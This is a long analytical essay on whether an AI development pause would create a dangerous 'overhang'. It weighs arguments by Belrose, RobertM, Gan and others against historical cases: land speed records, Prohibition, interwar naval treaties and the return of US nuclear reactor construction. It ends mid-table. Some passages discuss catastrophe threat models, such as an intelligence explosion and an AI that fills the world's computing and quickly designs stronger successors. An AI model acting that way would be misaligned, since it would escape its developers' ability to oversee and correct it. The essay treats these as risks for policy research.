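# Whether technologies that returned after long restraint came back safer or pent up, and what this says about an AI pause

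## What the overhang objection claims and how a return can be judged

An AI pause is a halt to developing more capable AI models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Later proposals ask for much more. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

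Supporters of an AI pause want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. One of their opponents' answers, the overhang objection, is that capability would build up during the pause and emerge quickly when it ended, so the world would have less time to get used to the same powerful models. This is a prediction about what happens when a restraint ends, and people have restrained other technologies before. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and European law kept gene-edited crops out of almost all fields. All three technologies are now returning, and how they return is indirect evidence about what a pause would do.

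### How the argument runs

An overhang is the gap between what people could build or use immediately if a restraint ended and what they use while it holds. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, measures this gap for AI in factors of ten of training compute, the computing power used to train AI models. The essay warns that the word "overhang" has many meanings. The gap can consist of at least three different things.

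A compute overhang (many writers say "hardware overhang") consists of chips that developers could use for bigger or more numerous training runs. An algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers have discovered but nobody uses. A capability overhang consists of models that developers have already trained but hold back from some or all uses. Developers can put these to use at very different speeds, because a finished model needs little more than permission, while spare chips still need a training run and someone who knows how to do one at that size. Writers often use the word more loosely too. Tom Reed, summarising an interview in 2026, uses "product overhang" for the years of value that society could still draw from existing models if training stopped. That gap comes from slow adoption rather than from a rule, so it falls outside the definition here.

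With the terms in place, the objection goes like this:

1. A rule stops the largest training runs. Chip-makers go on making more and better chips, and researchers go on finding better methods.
2. These inputs pile up for as long as the rule holds.
3. The rule ends, and ends suddenly.
4. Developers put the stored inputs into new models, and capability jumps towards where it would have been without the rule.
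5. Safety researchers, companies and governments therefore get less time with models at each level before the next level arrives.

The overhang argument is older than the debate about pauses, and it was first used to argue for developing AI quickly. Its proponents reasoned that if the smartest AI systems always needed a large share of the world's chips, no single discovery could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), gave the company's version in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. If powerful AI comes sooner, he wrote, its takeoff (the climb from the first such system to much stronger ones) is likely to be slower, "due to less of a compute overhang".

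Later in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used the overhang argument against pauses. She noted that the computation a dollar buys on graphics chips had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 in ten years and 256 in twenty. If a government lifted a pause all at once, developers would get the whole gain on the same day. She thought lifting it gradually would soften the jump without removing it, and she doubted that anyone would manage to do so, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressure to end it quickly would grow. In her view, almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lies in sudden jumps, because when each model is only a little stronger than the last, people can use the tested one to help with the new one and can correct mistakes.

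Her figures are weaker evidence against short pauses than against long ones. At the same rate, a two-year pause would build up a factor of only about 1.7, and the six-month pause in the open letter about 1.15. A short pause produces a large overhang only if one counts the growing stock of chips as well as their improving price. The economist Li Gan (2026) counts both in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two rival countries that agree to stop. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows by a factor of 16 in two years. On the day the pause starts, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years of honest compliance, it would need 5.74 months, because the inputs have grown even though neither side has advanced its models. These numbers describe a scenario, not the real United States or China, but the mechanism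 is the one the objection assumes.

Matthew Barnett, writing in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, also expected that capabilities might leap "almost overnight" when a pause ended, and by more the longer it had lasted. But he thought people would foresee this and might then keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. His main worry was a pause that nobody dares to end. He put the chance of legal limits that hold back advanced AI for more than a decade, with no predictable end date, at between 10% and 50%. This worry is hard to fit with Belrose's argument because, as AI Impacts points out, a restraint that never ends and that nobody evades produces no jump, however much potential has built up. In that case, the harm comes from the restraint being permanent.

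Algorithms can pile up in the same way as chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) raises this concern about the AI Futures Project's proposal, under which companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using every banned technique at once, and stored compute would speed up progress further. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, would run 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. What would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second. Other plans try to prevent this buildup. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict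 research as well as hardware, which would leave less to release to the extent that it worked.

### A worked example

The objection holds only if the rule ends suddenly, which could happen in many ordinary ways. AI Impacts lists an expiry date that the government lets pass, a condition that developers meet, a repeal, a court ruling, and a scare about a rival's progress. Progress must also return to its old course, and AI Impacts gives two simple models of how it might. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and developers catch up to it afterward. In the other, progress resumes from where it stopped, at the old rate.

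Suppose progress runs at 1 unit a year from level 0. Without a pause, it reaches level 1.5 in year 1.5 and level 3 in year 3. If a two-year pause begins in year 0 and progress then runs at 3 units a year, it reaches the old trend in year 3. This is catch-up growth, meaning progress that is faster after a restraint than before it and moves back towards the old trend. The table compares this case with a slower catch-up at 2 units a year and a restart at the old rate.

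| Course of progress | Level 1.5 arrives | Level 3 arrives | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | year 1.5 | year 3 | 1.5 years |
| Pause, then 3 units a year | year 2.5 | year 3 | 0.5 years |
| Pause, then 2 units a year | year 2.75 | year 3.5 | 0.75 years |
| Pause, then 1 unit a year | year 3.5 | year 5 | 1.5 years |

With full catch-up, level 1.5 comes a year late, level 3 comes on time, and the time between them shrinks to a third. With a restart at the old rate, every level comes two years late and the time between levels doesn't change. No level in any row arrives earlier than it would have without the pause.

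If level 3 is the dangerous one, then under full catch-up it arrives after three years with or without a pause. The pause only moves one year from the period with stronger models to the period before them. It therefore does harm if a year of safety work with the stronger models is worth more than a year without them, and good if it is worth less. Under the slower catch-up, safety researchers gain 1.25 years below level 1.5 and lose 0.75 years above it, so the pause does harm only if a year above that level is worth more than about 1.7 years below it. Under a plain restart, they lose no time at any level.

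AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in the middle of these rows but says it doesn't know where. It doubts that AI would fully catch up after a pause because each advance helps produce the next. A very large training run goes better if the same laboratory did one a tenth the size a year earlier. Released models also bring in revenue, investors, data and staff, and they speed up research directly. A pause cuts off much of this, and a stock of idle chips doesn't replace it. Less is lost if the rule restrains only use, stopping deployment but allowing research, because a laboratory that can train models but not release them still learns how to build the next one.

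### Net harm, or less help than it seems

Critics who raise overhang often leave it unclear whether they think a pause makes things worse or only produces a delay shorter than the pause itself. The slower catch-up in the table is an example of the second. A two-year pause there delays level 3 by six months, which is much less than two years but may still be worth having.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, which the LessWrong writer RobertM wrote in August 2023 and published later, relies on this distinction. He argued that critics must establish two claims to show that a pause would do net harm. The first is that most progress in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) must come from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound would be so fast that researchers would end up with less alignment progress at the same level of capability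 than they would have had without a pause. He set aside the first claim and disputed the second. Delay is the direct effect of a pause and overhang is a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but he thought the burden of proof was on whoever claims that this one does.

RobertM compared the most favorable version of the smooth path, ten steps of one capability point each, with a path that gains nothing for nine steps and then ten points in the last. Preferring the smooth path assumes that danger begins at 10 points rather than at 9, 7 or 2. If it begins at 2, most of the smooth climb exposes people to danger instead of letting them practice for it. The preference also assumes that the last step would bring all ten points. He doubted this, because a pause lowers demand for everything that goes into a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). Chip-makers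 would invest and build less, fewer people would enter the field, and the tools for very large training runs would improve more slowly. Many of these developments have to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to work through much of the overhang as they would have needed without a pause.

His last point was that developers would probably not use up an overhang fast enough for a pause to take away much of the time with strong models. People who value that time usually expect the final stretch of development to take a couple of years even without a pause, so developers would have to use up the overhang in months.

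Commenters on the post objected most strongly to the argument about demand. One pointed out that Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, also sells to video gamers, and that people would go on buying chips to run the models they already had. The same commenter reckoned that a three-year pause would bring a 64-fold gain in compute per dollar, another 64-fold from algorithms, and 8-fold from bigger budgets, or about 32,000-fold in all. The figure for compute per dollar looks too high. It assumes three new generations of graphics card in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years. Belrose's rate would give a factor of 2.3 over the same period. Another commenter made a better objection, that the only pause anyone is likely to get would cap the largest training runs and leave other research alone, which would keep perhaps 90% of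 the overhang problem. RobertM's argument from falling demand is much weaker for that kind of pause than for a broad, long one, where it is strong.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the older case for speed by denying that steady progress keeps change gradual. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, since the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level minds was continuous and still went too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that filled much of the world's computing capacity might soon find the algorithms and chip designs for a thousand faster successors. And where training takes more hardware than running, every finished training run frees chips for a great many copies, even without a pause. They also argue that growing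 more AI systems sooner does not teach anyone how to align them. They add that Altman used overhang as a reason to hurry and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

That last point bears on Altman's sincerity but hardly on the argument. The point about thresholds matters more, because if a jump is coming anyway, critics can't blame the pause for it. An overhang could still do harm, though, since a bigger stock of idle chips would presumably make the same jump bigger.

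Compressing development into less time can itself lower risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month climb from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything, with compute again doubling every six months. By his formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final level by only about five months, because the laboratory resumes with more compute and crosses every later level faster. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points from a starting value of 75%, because the world spends less time alongside each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because it holds the world at a level where the model in use is already dangerous. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so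 the size of the effect means little. The result holds if the danger of advancing grows in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, fast catch-up could add risk, and the overhang objection requires something like this to be true.

### Four tests for a return

How fast a restrained technology comes back is a question of fact that none of this settles. AI Impacts thought past cases would be good evidence but doubted that close ones exist, since a close one would need an equivalent of training compute that kept growing until an outside force imposed a pause. Jeffrey Heninger later searched for sudden catch-up anyway, in fields as different as land speed records and warships. Looser analogies can still be informative if one asks the same questions about each.

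One test of whether a technology came back safer is whether it does less harm per unit of use than before. The unit might be a flight, a hectare or a quantity of electricity. Total harm is a poor measure because a ban lowers it by reducing use, even if the technology has not improved. Operating records count for more than design calculations, because a reactor that has never run has only a predicted safety record.

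One test is whether the new rule is a performance standard, meaning that it limits a measured harm or result and leaves the method free. A ban on flying faster than sound restricts speed, while a limit on noise at the ground restricts the nuisance itself and lets anyone fly who can build a quiet enough aircraft. The test doesn't measure strictness, so a looser rule can pass where a harsher one fails. Similarly, AI Impacts advises anyone who caps training compute to plan what will replace the cap, and suggests safety audits of training runs.

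A return was faster than the earlier growth if the technology added more units per year after the restraint than before it. Percentage growth is misleading because anything that restarts from near zero doubles quickly. The date on which a law changes is also a poor measure of the return's speed, since a ban can end in a day but the factories can take ten years to build.

The hardest question is whether the safety gains would have come without the restraint, because nobody can rerun history. Countries that never imposed the restraint offer some evidence, as do related technologies that were not restrained and records of who paid for the improvements and why. Better materials and faster computers would have arrived anyway. A restraint may even have slowed safety improvements, because operators learn from experience.

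A technology can come back both safer and pent up. Suppose harm per flight halves during a long ban, and within a year of the ban ending, airlines fly three times as much as they did before it. Total harm is then 50% higher than before the ban, even though every flight would meet a noise limit set for each aircraft.

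## Land speed records, Prohibition and warships: the search for sudden catch-up

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had behaved as the overhang objection predicts. His one-word summary in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* was "No". Many technologies depend on an input that improves separately, as cars depend on engines, so he looked for cases in which a war or a law had stopped work on the technology but not on its input.

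Heninger used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) contains 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in jumps, from bridge spans to explosives. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

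It matters whether a stall had an outside cause, because a technology that stalls when the next step is hard has no unused potential for a change in the law to release. The graph that looked most like sudden catch-up was for fibre-optic cables. Their capacity (data rate multiplied by distance) rose steadily, stalled, and then shot back up to the trend. It stalled because the fourth generation of cable needed three big design changes at once, while most generations needed only one. The fourth generation therefore came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, because each design ran into diminishing returns until physicists developed another. No rule held back either technology, so neither is evidence about what happens when a rule ends.

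### The land speed record

Only one series, land speed records, came close to passing these tests. In August 1939 John Cobb set a record of about 369 mph. The Second World War then stopped record attempts. Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947, and nobody beat that until 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet car. Over the next 27 months he and his rivals raised the record to 600.6 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the main leap and 164 mph a year during it.

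Heninger attributes the leap to the supply of engines. Jet engines developed quickly in military aircraft during and after the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. But the record-breakers' engines came from warplanes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars*. Breedlove paid $500 for the type used in the F-86 Sabre fighter. Art Arfons, his main rival, paid $600 for the type used in the F-104 Starfighter and rebuilt it himself after General Electric refused him a service manual. This makes the case a better example of overhang than Heninger's version does, because a few drag racers got the benefit of two decades of improvement for very little money after a far larger industry had paid for it.

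A rule that Heninger does not discuss also kept jet cars out of the official car records. Motor Sport's *Flying Caduceus jet car heads to auction* (2026) says that in the 1950s the FIA, the governing body of motor sport, required the engines of record cars to drive the wheels. A jet pushes the car directly. The FIA's obituary *Craig Breedlove* (2023) confirms that the federation refused his 1963 record for this reason, while its motorcycling counterpart accepted the three-wheeled car as a motorcycle and sidecar. In December 1964 the two bodies agreed to recognize any vehicle that ran on wheels. Arfons had already reached 536 mph by then, so the agreement cannot have caused the leap in speed, though the old rule may have discouraged people from building jet cars sooner.

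Heninger notes that the record never quite returned to its old trend and soon stalled again. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 rises by about 14 mph a year. It passes 600 mph in 1956 and reaches roughly 725 mph by the time Breedlove drove at 600, so that speed came about nine years late. But the climb from 407 to 600 mph took a little over two years, compared with 14 at the prewar rate. The overhang objection is about this kind of compressed progress, and the rest of the car had not improved as fast as the engine. On his 526 mph run in October 1964, Breedlove lost both parachutes, melted brakes that were only meant for speeds below 180 mph, and ended up in a brine lake.

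The same series contains two other long plateaus, which AI Impacts dates from 1909 and 1970. After the first, the record rose at about its earlier rate, with no catch-up. Too few records followed the second to tell whether catch-up occurred.

### Prohibition

The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Producers abroad carried on throughout, and American industry in general became more efficient, so cheaper ways of making alcohol could have been available by the time of repeal. Heninger could not find out whether they were, because the way officials reported economic data changed too much in those years for him to compare costs before and after the ban.

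He did find estimates that alcohol consumption was lower after Prohibition than before it. That is evidence against a surge in use, which is one kind of pent-up return. It is weak evidence about production methods, because repeal came during the Great Depression, when distillers could have become more efficient even though their customers had less to spend.

### Why examples might be scarce

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. The first is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban usually still exists when it is due to expire, and the opposing industry has less money and influence than before. When a ban does end, stricter rules than the original ones often replace it, as happened after the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Heninger also cites Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) on policies that voters in US states decided by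 narrow margins. The share still in force fell to about 40% within a few decades and was still about 40% after a century, so most of these policies ended fairly soon. The figures are a better fit for Heninger's claim that bans end only in part than for his claim that they last.

His second explanation is that money and talent leave. Companies developing a new technology often make no profit and depend on investors who believe in its future, and even a temporary ban weakens that belief. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but people who had changed careers would take longer, and students would have chosen other fields.

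The third explanation, which RobertM also gave, is falling demand. An input improves more slowly when it loses a major customer. Builders of record cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine-makers lost almost no business when the record attempts stopped. If this explanation is right, overhangs should appear mainly where the restrained technology accounts for a small share of a large industry's sales. The land speed record fits, but one case is weak evidence.

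### The American navy between the wars

Several readers thought Heninger had found overhangs and then explained them away. One pointed to nuclear power, where engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have mostly not built. Even this reader expected slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt. Another reader proposed the US Navy between the world wars, which is a harder case for Heninger because rival governments agreed to stop building a weapon.

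In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. The first three accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in battleships and battle cruisers. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, the totals were below existing levels, so most signatories scrapped many battleships. The treaty did not limit the numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The United States, Britain and Japan limited those in 1930. The system broke down after 15 January 1936, when Japan's delegates walked out of talks in London.

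The reader counted seven large American carriers at the start of the war and 27 new ones by 1945. By one set of figures, the navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft had also improved greatly while the treaties limited the ships that carried them. Heninger found an apparent overhang for the American navy, possibly one for the Italian navy, and none for the other great powers. After consulting the blogger who writes Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, he decided that the figures were too poor to use because they mixed warships with supply vessels and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. He added that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation and on how much a country chooses to spend.

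The written histories mostly support him. According to EagleSpeak (2008), a blog that draws on the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy had fallen well below the treaty limits by the early 1930s, so the treaties were not the main thing holding it back. The shortfall was probably in smaller ships, since StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that after the 1930 treaty the United States had as many battleships and battle cruisers as Britain, with over 35% more heavy guns. Congress's budget held back the other classes. In 1934, two years before the Japanese walkout, Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, a program to build the fleet up to the treaty maximum. Even so, according to *World War II*, an online history of the rearmament, nearly all the American battleships in service when war came dated from the First World War or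 just after it.

Governments also lifted the limits on battleships in stages. *The Battleship Holiday*, a history of the treaties' effect on ship design, describes how later agreements still restricted size and firepower after building resumed in the 1930s. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* (2019) concludes that the treaties had held down the size and cost of battleships reasonably well. When Japan refused to sign the 1936 treaty, the cap on guns rose from 14 inches to 16, and designs grew incrementally.

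The inputs had also decayed, much as Heninger's third explanation would predict. Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, blames the shortage of naval orders in the 1920s and early 1930s for the severe financial difficulties of the Scottish yards that built many of Britain's warships. One yard failed, and he doubts that many of the others would have survived without rearmament. When Britain wanted more battleships in 1936 and 1937, the bottleneck was the time needed to make heavy guns, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. Accumulated ideas about ship design were of little use without factories that could make the guns.

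Aircraft are the best support for the reader's argument, because the treaties did not stop their development. But navies had carriers throughout the period and could add better aircraft as these became available, so much of this progress did not accumulate unused. The huge number of carriers in 1945 came from wartime spending, and the United States probably would not have paid for so many in peacetime, even without the treaties.

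Still, Heninger's point about spending only partly removes the worry. Japan left the treaty system because it no longer accepted limits on its strength, and the rivalry that ended the limits also led governments to pay for ships. An arms agreement is most likely to collapse when its members most want to build, so construction afterward can be very fast even if no unused technology has accumulated.

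### Whether the graphs could have shown an overhang

The Performance Curve Database is a poor place to look for bans. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) analyzed 62 of its series, for products such as beer, aluminum and transistors. They required at least ten years of figures with no year missing, and their longest series ran for 39 years. A ban that stopped production would probably leave a gap and disqualify the series. They also noted that annual production rarely fell by much. Heninger used 135 entries, and if the others resemble these 62, few of the 135 can contain a long halt with a clear trend on both sides.

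His other source suits the question better in one respect, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked sudden. Of the 38 trends it measured, 20 contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. A collection with so many jumps should contain overhangs if they are common, yet Heninger found that jumps more often followed accelerating growth than a pause. But AI Impacts did not select for technologies that had been restrained. Its series on Royal Navy battleships, for example, stops in 1876, almost half a century before the Washington treaty.

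The results also depend on how one draws the trend. AI Impacts found four jumps of between 12 and 25 years in the land speed records, the survey's best example of sudden catch-up, when it split the records into several periods. It found no jump of more than ten years when it fitted a single straight line to all of them, which is also a reasonable method. Heninger's test was also stricter than the overhang objection requires. He looked for growth that returned to the old trend, but a partial catch-up also leaves people less time between one level and the next.

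The relevant sample is therefore much smaller than "several hundred graphs" suggests. It includes only technologies that stopped for an outside reason, had an input that kept improving, and later became free to resume. Heninger identifies one such case with usable data, the land speed record, where progress did speed up. Prohibition might be a second, but the cost figures are missing. If half of all such restraints ended in sudden catch-up, a sample of two would still contain no example a quarter of the time, while a sample of ten would contain none only about once in a thousand.

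The survey is decent evidence that the whole sequence of restraint, buildup and sudden release is rare. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after a government imposes a restraint and then lifts it. Heninger thinks that after a pause AI would more likely advance at its old rate or more slowly, but his three explanations support this view more than the graphs do.

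## New reactor designs in the United States

One of Heninger's readers suggested that nuclear power is an overhang he missed, and the United States is the obvious place to check. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, then none for three decades. Two reactors of a newer design now run in Georgia, and in March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, allowed a company to build a very different kind in Wyoming.

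The gap arose because utilities almost everywhere stopped ordering new plants. There was no national ban, though a few states stopped approving plants, as California did in 1976. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and then grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Construction also ran far over budget, interest rates rose, and changes in safety rules forced builders to redo finished work.

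In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Orders for new reactors had collapsed several years earlier, so the accident can't have started the decline, but it made a recovery much less likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licenses for almost a year afterward, which was the closest the country came to a deliberate pause. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactors in all, but they finished dozens they had already begun, and the number in operation kept rising until 1990.

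People still disagree about how much of the gap regulation caused. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes a White House spokesperson who thinks regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. Safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas and scarce financing. One of these advocates is Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety. He calls the current loosening of the rules an experiment that will show who is right.

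### Cooling without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. This decay heat starts at about 6% of full power and falls to about 1% within a few hours, which is still enough to melt the fuel if the heat isn't removed. Older American plants mostly remove it with pumps that need electricity from the grid or diesel generators. Designs with passive safety rely instead on gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of hot fluids.

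The AP1000, a water-cooled reactor from the American company Westinghouse, is the passive design that utilities have built. If it loses all outside power, valves open a loop between the reactor and a heat exchanger in a large tank of water inside the containment building. Hot water rises from the reactor into the heat exchanger, cools and sinks back. After some hours the water in the tank boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel and drains back into the tank. Air and a film of water from a second tank, on the roof, cool the outside of the steel. The roof tank holds enough water for three days, and then operators have to refill it.

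If a pipe breaks, the reactor loses water that must be replaced. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* lists an automatic depressurization system among the features that set the AP1000 apart from older plants. This system opens valves to lower the pressure until water from the tank can flow in by gravity. Some equipment still has to work, because the valves must open and the instruments run on batteries.

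TerraPower, which Bill Gates chairs, cools its Natrium reactor with liquid sodium instead of water. The core sits in a pool of sodium at close to atmospheric pressure. Sodium boils at about 880°C, hundreds of degrees above the reactor's working temperature, so it stays liquid without the high pressure that water needs. After a shutdown, the sodium circulates on its own and warms the wall of the reactor vessel. Air rises past the outside of the vessel and carries the heat away. This air flows all the time, so it needs no valve or operator to start it.

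The core also tends to shut itself down. When it overheats, the fuel and the metal around it expand, more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction weakens. In April 1986 engineers in Idaho tested this on an earlier sodium-cooled reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II. They disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the cooling pumps at full power. The reactor's power dropped to almost nothing, without damage to the reactor.

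### Core damage estimates and what they omit

Regulators compare designs partly by core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year of operation that would badly damage a reactor's fuel. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace the further failures that would have to follow, estimate the probability of each chain and add these up. The NRC's *Severe Accidents*, a chapter of its AP1000 review, sets two goals for the design, fewer than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and fewer than one large release of radioactivity per million.

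The table compares the AP1000 with older plants. The figures for Sequoyah and Grand Gulf come from an NRC study of five plants, finished in 1990. The earthquake figure is from Southern Nuclear's *10 CFR 50.54(f) NTIF 2.1 Seismic PRA Submittal* (2017), and the AP1000 total is from *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), an exhibit in a licensing hearing. "Internal events" are equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, excluding fires and floods.

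| Reactor | Accidents counted | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal | all | under 100 |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee (older) | internal events | about 57 |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi (older) | internal events | about 4 |
| Vogtle 1 and 2, Georgia (older) | earthquakes only | 2.8 |
| AP1000 | internal events at full power | 0.24 |
| AP1000 | the same, plus fires, floods and shutdown periods | 0.51 |

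For internal events, the AP1000 estimate is about 17 times lower than Grand Gulf's and about 240 times lower than Sequoyah's. Differences this large probably reflect a real improvement, but its size depends heavily on which accidents analysts count. The AP1000's total leaves out earthquakes, which alone add 2.8 for the older Vogtle units, over five times that total. Two AP1000s stand on the same site, and if their earthquake risk were only a fifth of the older units', it would still exceed all their other estimated risk combined.

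In its 1990 study, the NRC advised caution with any figure below 10 per million reactor-years, because analysts may have missed some kinds of accident. Every AP1000 figure is far below that. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) adds that the NRC sets no minimum standards for these calculations, which cover only the reactor core even though spent fuel in storage pools is also dangerous. The AP1000's analysts also had to use failure rates from generic databases, which plant owners are supposed to update as they gain experience.

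Accidents have been more common than most of these estimates imply. Five power reactors have had large-scale meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 250 per million. That figure combines very different reactors, including Soviet ones, so it is a poor guide to the risk of any one design. The six AP1000s now running, four of them in China, have less than 40 reactor-years between them. Even if each had a 1% chance of melting down every year, there would be about a two-thirds chance of no meltdown so far.

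Natrium has no directly comparable figure. TerraPower used a method that weighs the likelihood of each accident against the radiation dose it would give someone at the edge of the site, which doesn't require a core damage frequency. Measured by harm per unit of electricity, the AP1000 is probably safer than the plants before it, though the evidence is mostly calculations. It is less certain whether Natrium is also safer than those plants.

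### Objections to Natrium

Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. In December 1995 several hundred kilograms leaked from a pipe at Monju, a Japanese demonstration reactor, and caught fire. The operator hid video of the damage, and the reactor hardly ran again. Russia's BN-600 had more than twenty sodium leaks in its first two decades, and over a dozen caused fires. Supporters of sodium reactors reply that the BN-600 has produced power since 1980 and that the fires did not damage its core.

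Natrium's designers have also kept water away from the sodium. In earlier plants, only thin metal tubes separated the two. In Natrium, according to POWER's *A Historic First*, an intermediate loop carries the heat to a store of molten salt, and the steam equipment stands apart from the reactor. This addresses most of the concern about sodium reacting with water, but not with air. Hot sodium can also react with the salt.

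Critics also point out that in many sodium reactors the chain reaction speeds up if the coolant boils, while in an ordinary American reactor it slows down. The designers rely on the coolant staying well below its boiling point and on the expansion demonstrated in the 1986 test. That test is good evidence that the mechanism works, but Natrium will produce about 13 times as much heat as the Idaho reactor did, and a larger core may behave differently.

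The dispute about containment is harder to settle. An AP1000 has a strong steel vessel around the reactor to hold in steam and radioactive material. TerraPower relies instead on a "functional containment", a series of barriers that together must keep any release within limits. The barriers include the fuel, the sodium (which traps much of the radioactive iodine and cesium), the reactor vessel and a second vessel around it. In 2018 the NRC's commissioners accepted this approach for reactors that aren't cooled by water. The NRC staff's main argument for allowing it in Natrium is that the sodium is at low pressure, so it provides no force to drive radioactive material out.

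This is a good argument about accidents that analysts have foreseen, but a containment building also protects people from accidents that nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted after a sequence of faults and errors that the operators had not trained for, and the building contained almost all of the most dangerous material. A functional containment depends more on analysts having listed the right accidents, and their list is least likely to be complete for a design that has never run.

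Sodium-cooled reactors have operated before. The Idaho reactor ran for 30 years, while some fuel melted at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966. But nobody has operated a Natrium plant, and only operation can show how often its pumps fail, its pipes leak or its staff make mistakes.

### The permit for Kemmerer Unit 1

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build the first Natrium plant, Kemmerer Unit 1, near a retiring coal plant in Wyoming. The NRC began its formal review that May. It had scheduled 27 months for the review and finished in about 18, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The commissioners voted for the permit on March 4, 2026, and the NRC staff issued it five days later. It was the first construction approval for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, and the first in more than 40 years for one not cooled by ordinary water, according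 to the NRC (2026).

The permit allows TerraPower to build the plant but not to run it. POWER reports that the commissioners expressly declined to approve the design, and that TerraPower must still submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built. This two-step process lets work start sooner, but the NRC will make its final judgment on the containment after the company has spent a lot of money on it. Utilities went through the same process in the 1970s, when late design changes were one reason for their overruns.

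The NRC did the fast review under its old rules, known as Part 50, so new regulations had little to do with the speed. It granted four exemptions, some of them because rules written for water-cooled reactors did not fit. A core team of staff handled the review and used audits extensively, and TerraPower had talked with them for years before applying. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, told POWER that such a gain in speed without major rule changes proved the worth of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up licensing. The gain could just as well suggest that the NRC needed better management more than looser rules. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, another think tank, told Camacho that the agency was already getting faster when the Trump administration arrived and treated it as the problem.

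### Better rules or only faster ones

Congress and the White House have made several changes at once, and they stand at different stages.

| Change | Main effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act (2024) | Tells the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily | In force |
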